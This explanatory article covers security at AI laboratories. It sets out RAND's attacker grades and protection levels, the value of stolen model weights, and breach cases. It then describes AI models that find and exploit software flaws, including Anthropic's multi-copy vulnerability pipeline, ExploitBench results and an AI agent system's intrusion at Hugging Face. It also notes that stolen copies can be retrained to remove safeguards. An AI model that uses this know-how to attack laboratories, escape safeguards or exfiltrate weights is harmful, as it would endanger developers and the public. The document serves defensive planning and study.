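# AI-enabled cyber attack and the security planning of AI laboratories

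## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Security at AI laboratories aims to keep advanced AI models away from people whom their developers have not authorised to hold them. AI-enabled cyber attack is the use of AI models to find flaws in software and break into computer networks. The two subjects are connected because a laboratory's strongest models may be good at the work needed to steal them. Discussion of both uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. The report defines five grades of attacker and five levels of protection, and lists 38 ways to gain access to a model.

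### What there is to steal

A large AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called model weights. Developers train the model by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. When training ends, the weights are fixed. By 2024, the weights of a frontier model, one of the strongest at a given date, already took up terabytes.

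Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The computing power costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is how the numbers fit together, from the weights file itself.

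*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, points out that a stolen training technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file can be used at once. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may not notice the theft, and it cannot get the copy back. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

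A laboratory cannot simply lock the file in a vault, because people and machines use it all day. RAND lists five settings that need protection:

- the clusters of chips on which training runs
- the research environment, where staff train finished models further and study them
- the laboratory's own internal use of its models
- the servers that answer outside customers
- the premises of any separate organisation that runs the model on its own machines

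Stray copies add to these: backups, snapshots left over from training, a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete.

### How a break-in goes

Most break-ins combine several small successes, each with its own name. Suppose a rival wants a bakery's recipes, which are stored on a server at its head office. The bakery's website runs on shop software with a programming mistake that lets an outsider give orders to the website's computer. Such a flaw, in software or in the way someone has configured it, is called a vulnerability. The rival has an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The software's maker learned of the mistake two months ago and published a patch, an update that removes it. Nobody at the bakery has installed the patch, so the exploit works and gives the rival initial access, a foothold on one machine inside the network.

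The recipes are on another machine, but the website's computer holds a saved password belonging to the technician who maintains it. Passwords and digital keys are called credentials, and an intruder who uses genuine ones appears on the network as a member of staff. The rival signs in as the technician, moves from machine to machine (lateral movement), gains broader permissions along the way (privilege escalation), reaches the recipe server and copies the recipes to an outside computer (exfiltration). The bakery still has its original recipes and opens as usual in the morning.

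Installing the patch would have stopped this rival at the first step. If the maker had not yet known of the mistake, or had not yet repaired it, there would have been no patch to install. A vulnerability with no fix is called a zero-day. Zero-days can stay secret for a long time. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its discovery by somebody else. Brokers sell zero-days for $10,000 to $2.5 million.

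A similar break-in happened at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. According to RAND, the attackers used a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after its maker had patched the flaw. They recorded the employee's password and used it to reach the company's sensitive material.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the resources available to a single operation, on a scale of operational capacities from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged.

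| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools and servers |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation instead |
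| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, across hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

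Each grade includes the abilities of those below it, and the boundaries between grades are points on a continuum. OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and ten-person criminal groups, which have far more resources, because RAND judges that defending against either costs about the same. The budgets cover only the specific operation, and a state that has spent twenty years building tools pays little extra to reuse them. It is therefore wrong to assume that an exploit costing half a million dollars is too expensive for the attackers who matter most.

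### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND sorts the routes an attacker could take to the weights, which it calls attack vectors, into nine groups. It found real cases of most of these routes, but few involved AI laboratories.

| Group | Routes | A case in RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceptive messages to staff opened Uber's systems in 2022 |
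| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for websites' identity, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
| Going round the main security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 |
| Routes specific to AI | 5 | Researchers recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
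| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Seventeen families of malicious software used USB devices to reach machines cut off from any network |
| Physical access | 7 | Impostors posing as night cleaners planted password recorders at a London bank |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A Cuban spy worked inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

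Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A laboratory with flawless software can still lose its weights if an employee takes a bribe or a forgotten backup sits on a poorly guarded server.

Software flaws offer different routes to attackers of different ability. The easiest route is to exploit flaws that already have a patch, at organisations that are slow to install it. Harder routes use flaws that the maker knows about but has not fully repaired, then individual zero-days, and finally a steady supply of zero-days, which RAND thinks only capable states are likely to have. Chinese law, for instance, requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the software's maker. An attacker with two zero-days may get past the first barrier but trip an alarm at the second, while one with fifty can defeat the alarm as well.

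### Five levels of protection

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, should stop the matching grade of attacker, OC1 to OC5. To decide what each level must contain, RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Experts rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack route was for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then placed defences against each route in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against them if it plans for state attackers but not if it plans only for criminals. RAND adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation.

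These are expert judgements, and those behind the top two levels rest on much weaker agreement than those behind the bottom two. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what OC4 and OC5 can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

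SL1 is what a company gets from modern devices, a reputable cloud provider and sensible settings. SL2 is competent ordinary security applied everywhere. The company keeps the weights only on servers, under strong encryption. Staff sign in with a physical security key, the system logs every access, and an outside firm tests the defences. The whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights. RAND does not account for insiders at SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system that goes no further than this level.

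SL3 starts from the assumption that the attacker has something unexpected, such as a zero-day, a colleague's account or a job at the laboratory. The largest change is that even people who work with the weights every day can no longer read them freely. RAND offers three arrangements:

- Staff use a small set of reviewed functions that return a model's answers, or the results they need for further training, and nothing from which they could easily rebuild the file.
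- Staff run whatever code they like next to the weights, in an environment that limits how much data can leave.
- Staff work freely on an isolated machine, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

For the second arrangement, RAND suggests limiting outflow to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and gives as one illustration a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. At that rate, a single dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte file. An attacker controlling all 50 accounts would need 20 months and would take 60 percent of the file a year, far above the suggested ceiling. A thief can also use a cruder copy that stores each number in less space, so RAND advises planners to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. At a tenth of the size, the 50 accounts would need only two months. The quota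 therefore works against a lone insider, but other measures are needed against an intruder who has taken over many accounts.

SL3 allows no more than 100 people to run code under the output limit, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Employees with access undergo extensive screening every six months, and outside testers receive staff credentials so that they can simulate an insider attack. The deadline for critical security updates shrinks from 21 days to seven on production systems and from seven days to two on personal devices. The security team must also maintain two independent layers of defence, and must believe that either would hold if the other failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole defence counts as having failed. These measures hinder researchers. RAND notes that popular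 tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings break the SL3 rules because they need full access to the weights.

At SL4, the weights are kept in physically separate facilities, hardware caps the outgoing data rate, the number of independent security layers doubles to four, and the security team has about 100 people. SL5 adds armed guards, raises the number of layers to eight, and cuts the network off from the outside except for uses critical to running the service. No one may be alone with the system. SL5 is also defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, whereas a system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" them.

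In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Commercial models have to serve customers over the internet, and ready-made products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. The proposed solution was a tamper-proof device that stores the weights, runs the model and physically cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no working example, and basic design questions were open, such as how the devices would share weights with one another during training. Some measures would take years to build, and a laboratory would probably need help from national security agencies. Engineers have since begun to specify the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision of a standard for data centres at that level.

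### A conditional scheme

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the framework as setting out what an organisation would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a given asset against an attacker of a given grade. RAND states that the levels do not by themselves imply how much security anyone needs. Nor does the framework forecast whether a state will mount an OC5 effort against a particular laboratory, which depends on the state's motives and priorities.

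The number of attempts also matters, because the feasibility scores describe a single operation. If a laboratory's defences fail against one OC4 operation in twenty, and it faces twenty independent operations, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 such operations a year, across all their targets.

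The scores also date from 2024. RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially, and that its evidence probably understated the threat even then, since most advanced state operations never become public. AI tools are an obvious source of change, because they may give a small team the capabilities listed in the definitions for a larger one.

### Closed and open-weight models

The scheme applies only to closed models, where the developer keeps the weights private and outsiders send requests to a service the developer controls. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, so there is no longer any point in guarding a particular copy.

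A developer that runs its model as a service can limit misuse in several ways. RAND's SL3 list includes blocking requests that seek dangerous content or try to trick the model into breaking its rules, limiting how fast each account can get answers, watching for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and suspending offenders. These safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere avoids them all. The thief can also train the copy further to remove any reluctance the developer trained into it, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

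An attacker who collects enough answers from a closed model can in principle reconstruct its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard this is, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. A limit of 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials would probably stretch the job to months. Distillation avoids the need to recover the weights, because the attacker uses the model's answers to train another model to imitate its behaviour. RAND lists countermeasures against both methods but rates them as less reliable than most of its other measures.

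## The argument for a rising protection level, and what weights are worth to a thief

RAND's framework describes what would stop each grade of attacker and leaves the laboratory to decide which grade to plan for. Many people who work on AI security think that grade keeps rising. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers. The paper warns that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities while the most advanced AI systems become more valuable targets. It rests on expert judgement, and it discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories.

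Written out in full, the argument for a rising protection level has six premises:

1. As AI models improve, their weights become more worth stealing.
2. The same progress automates work for which attackers otherwise need skilled people.
3. Attackers get hold of that automation.
4. Security measures that laboratories already have lose some of their effect as a result.
5. Defenders also gain from AI, but not enough to cancel the attackers' gain.
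6. Upgrading a laboratory's security takes longer than the threat takes to change.

If all six are true, the protection a laboratory needs keeps rising, security it buys early loses value, and it must start each upgrade well before it needs the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already advise organisations that may one day need the top two levels to plan the slowest items now, such as buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, even if completion is years away. In 2024 RAND proposed a tamper-proof device for storing weights, and in 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed it among the things to develop.

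### Required level, level reached and remaining risk

The required protection level of a set of weights is the lowest security level that keeps the chance of theft within a limit the planner accepts, against the attackers expected to want those weights at a given date. Let n be the number of serious attempts in a year, p the chance that a single attempt succeeds against a laboratory at a given level, and τ (the Greek letter tau) the highest yearly chance of theft that the planner accepts. A level is high enough if

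1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ τ

and the required level is the lowest one that passes this test. The formula treats attempts as independent. Where several grades of attacker are interested, each has its own n and p, and the planner multiplies together the chances of holding out against each. The value of τ depends on how much harm a theft would do.

A "level" here means RAND's list of measures as it stood in 2024. Because the list is fixed, the required level would rise from SL3 to SL4 if criminal syndicates became better equipped. If SL3 meant whatever currently stops a syndicate, the SL3 list would grow instead and the required level would stay at SL3. The laboratory has the same extra work either way, but a fixed list makes the change visible.

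The level reached is the highest level whose measures a laboratory has in working order. The remaining risk is the chance of theft at that level, the left-hand side of the formula. Suppose a laboratory at SL3 expects five serious attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and the planner accepts a yearly risk of 10 percent. The remaining risk is 9.6 percent, so SL3 is enough. If cheaper tools then raise the number of attempts to 50 while attackers' skill stays the same, the remaining risk rises to 64 percent. The level reached is still SL3, but the required level is now one at which each attempt has about a 0.2 percent chance of success, a tenth of the chance at SL3.

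The best public evidence of the security level that laboratories have reached is a December 2026 report in the *Financial Times*, which cited two people familiar with the matter who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account appears in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not verify the claim. SL3 is meant to protect against criminals and insiders, so whether it is enough for these companies depends on whether leading states are trying to take their weights, and how hard. Gekker and colleagues think that AI laboratories do face threats from states, and that no company can meet them alone.

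### Which conclusion survives if a premise fails

The six premises support different parts of the conclusion, so an error in one does not bring down the whole argument.

| If this is false | What still follows |
|---|---|
| Weights become more worth stealing | Attackers still get better tools, so laboratories must improve their defences, but no faster than a bank or a hospital must |
| AI progress automates attack work | Stronger attackers may still turn to AI laboratories as the prize grows. Each measure keeps its effect, so a laboratory that reaches the level built for the strongest attackers can stay there |
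| Attackers get hold of the automation | The rise waits until they do. Guarding the weights matters even more, since a theft would give the thief the tool |
| Existing measures lose effect | Attackers may still make more attempts, which raises the remaining risk, but security bought early works as well against each attempt as it did when new |
| Defenders gain too little to cancel the attackers' gain | A laboratory that keeps adopting new defensive tools holds its position, and one that stands still falls behind |
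| Upgrades take longer than the threat takes to change | The required level still rises, but a laboratory can wait for evidence of a stronger attacker and then upgrade |

The required protection level rises if weights become more valuable or if attackers gain an advantage over defenders. More valuable weights attract more and stronger attackers, and a more harmful theft gives the planner reason to accept less risk. The claim that existing security weakens over time does not depend on the value of weights, but it needs more support. It holds only if AI automates attack work, attackers have that automation, it defeats measures already in place, and defenders fail to make up the difference.

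### What a thief gains

Stolen frontier weights have no published price, so one has to infer their worth from what a thief could do with them that would be harder by other means, such as training a similar model, paying for access to the original, or downloading an open-weight model. Weights therefore become more worth stealing only if the best closed models keep a useful lead over these alternatives. A model far more capable than last year's can be less worth stealing if anyone can download something almost as good.

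The saving in training cost is the easiest gain to measure. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so an OC4 operation at the top of its $10 million budget pays for itself if it succeeds more than about one time in eight. An OC5 operation may cost up to $1 billion, five times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, so no state would mount one merely to save money on a model of that generation. It would be worthwhile only if training became far more expensive, or if the thief wanted something that money cannot easily buy, such as a strong model now rather than in two years. The saving also means little to a criminal group that would never have trained a model.

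The second gain is a model without safeguards. Criminals already use companies' stolen credentials to run AI models at the companies' expense, or sell the access on, a practice that security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of $1 million for some victims before they cut off the access. For a criminal who only wants free use of a good model, stealing credentials is much easier than stealing weights, and the victim pays for the computing power. But a stolen account, unlike a stolen copy of the weights, remains subject to the developer's safeguards. The weights are therefore worth most to people whose requests the developer would refuse, or who need to hide their requests from it.

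A developer would refuse to let its model be used to break into other organisations, but a thief with the weights could use it that way. Stealing a model that is good at intrusion would therefore spread automated attack tools, and the thief could use the model against the next laboratory. The thief's gain depends on how much better the model is at attack work than anything the thief could already run.

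Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival one year behind who acquired a full year's ideas could do with $100 million of computing power what would otherwise take almost $300 million, and could do so again with every later model. The weights would reveal only some of these ideas. A thief who wanted the ideas might do better to read the laboratory's documents or listen to its staff, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to obtain them. They allow that a laboratory might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at only SL2, if it thinks attackers are likelier to go after the weights. Protecting the ideas better than the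 weights would make less sense, since stolen weights give away some of the ideas.

Distillation is another option for rival AI companies, and it does not require breaking into the laboratory. In September 2026, three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the models involved. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the attackers want to understand how a model reasons as well as collect its answers.

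The campaigns are good evidence that well-funded organisations want the capabilities of frontier models, though that evidence rests on one government's accusation. But they also suggest that a company can get some of those capabilities through the developer's service, which lowers what it would pay or risk to steal the weights. Stealing the weights would still give it an exact copy of the model, including abilities that the service withholds.

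### Running the stolen model

The thief must have enough computing power to use the weights. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but open-weight models give an idea of it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a 2026 news bulletin from DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, and the thief needs 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. At half a byte per weight, which loses some quality, eight chips are barely enough.

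An ordinary home computer can't run a stolen frontier model, but a company, a university or a criminal group with money to rent machines can. For a thief with modest needs, running the model is cheap compared with training it. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens. Chips are a much bigger constraint for a thief who wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies at once. A state short of advanced chips might therefore steal a frontier model and be able to use it only on a small scale.

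The need for computing power also limits who can use the weights more than who can steal them. An employee with no suitable chips could steal the file and sell it to someone who has them, or publish it. If it were published, every group that can rent the machines would get the same benefit without having to steal it.

### How stolen weights lose value

The main objection to the idea that weights are increasingly valuable to thieves is that a stolen model is soon out of date. A thief who takes the best model in the world may find within a year that several others are better, and that some of them are free. On this view, each set of weights needs strong protection for only a limited time, and guarding old weights as heavily as new ones wastes money.

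The objection is largely right, and the eight-month halving gives a rough measure of it. A model that cost $78 million to train would cost a competitor about $39 million to match after eight months and just under $10 million after two years. By then, a $10 million OC4 operation would cost more than it saved in training, even if certain to succeed. The calculation assumes that the trend to 2023 continues, that the price of computing power stays the same, and that the competitor knows the newer methods.

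This decay makes slow theft less rewarding. Under RAND's illustrative SL3 output limit, an intruder controlling all 50 accounts would need 20 months to copy a one-terabyte file, and by then the cost of matching the model would have fallen to under a fifth of the original. If the file were shrunk to a tenth of its size, copying would take two months and the model would keep about 84 percent of its replacement value. A limit on outgoing data is therefore much more useful if it delays the thief by more than a year rather than a few weeks.

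The other gains fade at different speeds. A stolen model keeps its abilities, including any dangerous ones, and its advantage as an attack tool lasts until downloadable models match it at attack work. How long that takes depends on the open-weight lag, the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones. If open-weight developers left out a dangerous ability, or governments stopped them from releasing it, a closed model with that ability could stay valuable for many years. Research ideas that the thief has already put into later models also remain useful after the stolen weights are obsolete.

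Even a short-lived advantage can do harm. An intelligence service with a model that finds zero-days better than anyone else's could use it for six months and keep the access it gained for much longer. A laboratory that was slow to notice the theft would have lost its chance to warn anyone by the time the model was out of date.

The objection changes which files need the strongest protection, but a laboratory that keeps making frontier models will always have new ones that do. It can move old models into cheaper storage and keep its scarce high-security capacity for the newest, if it first checks what the old ones can do. It also has to protect a model before release. A partly trained model is less useful than a finished one, but a thief with enough chips could complete the training, and nobody outside the laboratory yet has access to anything like it.

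Faster progress shortens the useful life of each stolen model, but it may also raise the model's peak value, because each new model can do more that others cannot. If progress at the frontier stalled, existing weights would keep their value until competitors caught up, and then little would be left worth stealing. The premise that weights become more worth stealing therefore holds for the newest set at each date, not for any particular set over time, and only as long as closed models keep their lead.

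### The public record of theft

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted came from people the developer or its customer had trusted with the weights. But intruders had accessed other things that AI companies wanted to keep private.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder is not believed to have reached algorithms or training data, and appeared to be an individual without government ties. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, who learned of the breach from the press the following year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, argued that a state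 such as China could have got into the same system.

In the next case, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, broke into three services that store or run AI models for customers: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that they reached millions of confidential items, including customers' private models, and that the companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them. In July 2026, an AI agent system carried out a real intrusion at Hugging Face from start to finish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

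The closest thing to weight theft since the International AI Safety Report happened that autumn at Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, the company discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. In a second breach, on 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder went through that provider to run an unauthorised job on the machines.

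Fireworks said in its first notice, on 9 October, that intruders had reached customers' secrets, the credentials that let programs connect to other services. At that point it had found no sign that account or model data had leaked. A month later, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said in an updated notice that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the update, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The Russian business magazine Инк also lists weights among the compromised data.

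These reports establish that intruders reached weights that were not public, but not that anyone stole a frontier model. Fireworks helps developers use open models (Gil, *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*), so the unfinished models were probably versions of freely available ones that customers were adapting. In that case, a thief would have gained the customer's adaptations and little else. Some accounts describe access to the files and others a leak, and none reports that anyone has used or sold the weights.

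The intruders seem to have wanted something other than the weights. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated group involved in LLMjacking, and the credentials proved more useful than the models. Инк reports that an intruder obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had given to Fireworks. The intruder then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Uber, another customer, was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal details such as their licence numbers. The case is weak evidence that criminals want weights, but stronger evidence that they could reach weights through a supplier's machines. A laboratory that lets another company run its model has to count that company's defences, and those of its cloud provider, as part of its own.

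In autumn 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations using a device behind a television in a company conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* notes that he was charged under a recording law and was not accused of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. The employee's lawyer called the allegations out of character. That same autumn, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September, said on a podcast that he was 90 percent sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he complained that the laboratories vet staff much less strictly than defence contractors do. Weaker vetting would make spying easier, but it is not evidence that spying has happened.

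The lack of a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by a state. If half of all thefts became public within a year, a year without reports would halve the odds that one had taken place. If only one in ten did, the odds would fall by just a tenth. A criminal group would want to sell or publish the weights, and a frontier model on the black market would be hard to hide, so the lack of reports is good evidence that no such group has succeeded. A state could keep the weights on its own machines and tell nobody, and the laboratory would have no missing file to alert it, because the thief would have taken a copy.

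## Automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws

The argument for a rising protection level assumes that AI progress automates work that attackers otherwise need skilled people to do. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits is a good test of this assumption, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their strongest models could do this work on some of the most heavily tested software. Outside tests support part of their claims.

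### The stages of the work

A security researcher can look for flaws in the bakery's shop software by reading its source code, the text its programmers wrote, or by probing the running program from outside. Large programs contain far more code than one person can study, so experts rely on their sense of where mistakes are likely, such as in the code that handles whatever strangers type into the order form. Some probing is already automatic. In fuzzing, a computer feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes.

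She then notices something suspicious in the code, perhaps that the order form accepts a longer name than the program can store. She types in a very long name, and the program crashes every time. She now has a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real.

A crash may be of little use to a thief. The researcher has to judge whether an outsider could trigger it on the real website, and whether it would only take the site offline or could let someone control the computer. Building the exploit is often the hardest part, because modern systems place data at unpredictable locations in memory and run risky parts of a program in a sandbox, which is walled off from the rest of the machine. An exploit may have to get past several such defences reliably, since a failed attempt can alert the victim.

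Few people can do all of this on well-defended software. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's coding tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he told a security conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

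Until recently, models needed much more help. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 found a zero-day in the Linux kernel for the security researcher Sean Heelan. Heelan judged in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the model had a reasonable chance of solving problems that involved fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The kernel has more than 40 million lines. Companies now get around this limit by dividing a program among many copies of a model.

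Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it announced in April 2026 and gave at first only to selected partners for defensive work:

1. The model scores each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate copies take one file each, starting with the highest scores. A copy reads the code, forms a guess and runs the program to test it, as often as it needs to.
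3. Each copy reports either that it found nothing, or a flaw with a proof of concept.
4. Another copy reads the reports and discards flaws that are real but trivial.
5. Human specialists check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that would let them run code on a remote machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The opening instruction was a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." People still chose the target and checked the results, but the model did the work in between.

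Automated tools for finding software flaws have long produced false alarms. These are less of a problem for errors in how a program uses memory, because a standard tool detects such errors as the program runs. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 memory errors found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. For Mythos Preview, a later model, contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Both sets of reports had already been filtered, and Anthropic chose to concentrate on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. No equally reliable tool exists for checking reports of logic errors, such as a missing permission check.

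### ExploitBench

Turning a proof of concept into a working exploit can take much more work. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how much of that work a model can do. It used 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each one. The model received the source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can find flaws. The model had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action, and three attempts at each flaw.

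Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities, grouped into five steps. Software built into V8 checks the important ones by setting challenges that change from round to round, so the model can't pass by copying an answer or claiming success. For four of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each step in the best of three attempts.

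| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Reach beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The publicly available models in May 2026 mostly got no further than the sandbox. Many stalled before using all their turns, which led Lee and Brumley to think that reasoning limited them more than budget did. GPT-5.5 reached the last step on one flaw, for $17.80, using OpenAI's own coding tool. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average.

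Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the benchmark in July with the companies' safeguards switched off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choosing. Their average score was 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The score is much higher than the share of flaws they fully exploited because it gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in the test, scored less than half that and fully exploited none of the flaws.

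By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score for the model of that name on the original benchmark. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the old flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5 percent, down from 78.5 percent on the original. Some of the drop may come from a stricter measure, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. But 5.5 percent is still a steep fall, since the leading models in July had fully exploited about half of the older flaws. Either the models had learned something about the old flaws or the new ones are harder.

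Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memory, but they have evidence that it was not the whole explanation. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately dismissed as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information on the technique. Astra's 39.0 percent is the more useful number for a laboratory anyway, because the laboratory may not have patched recent flaws yet.

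The last step also gives an attacker less than it sounds. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, compare it to taking control of one browser tab. An attacker would still have to escape from the tab into the rest of the computer, without knowing exactly which version the victim runs or what security software is in place. Lee and Brumley did not test any of this.

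*ExploitGym*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, covers a wider range of software. It contains 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and the main test switches some defences off. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Some attempts succeeded even with common defences on.

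### Zero-days found by Mythos Preview

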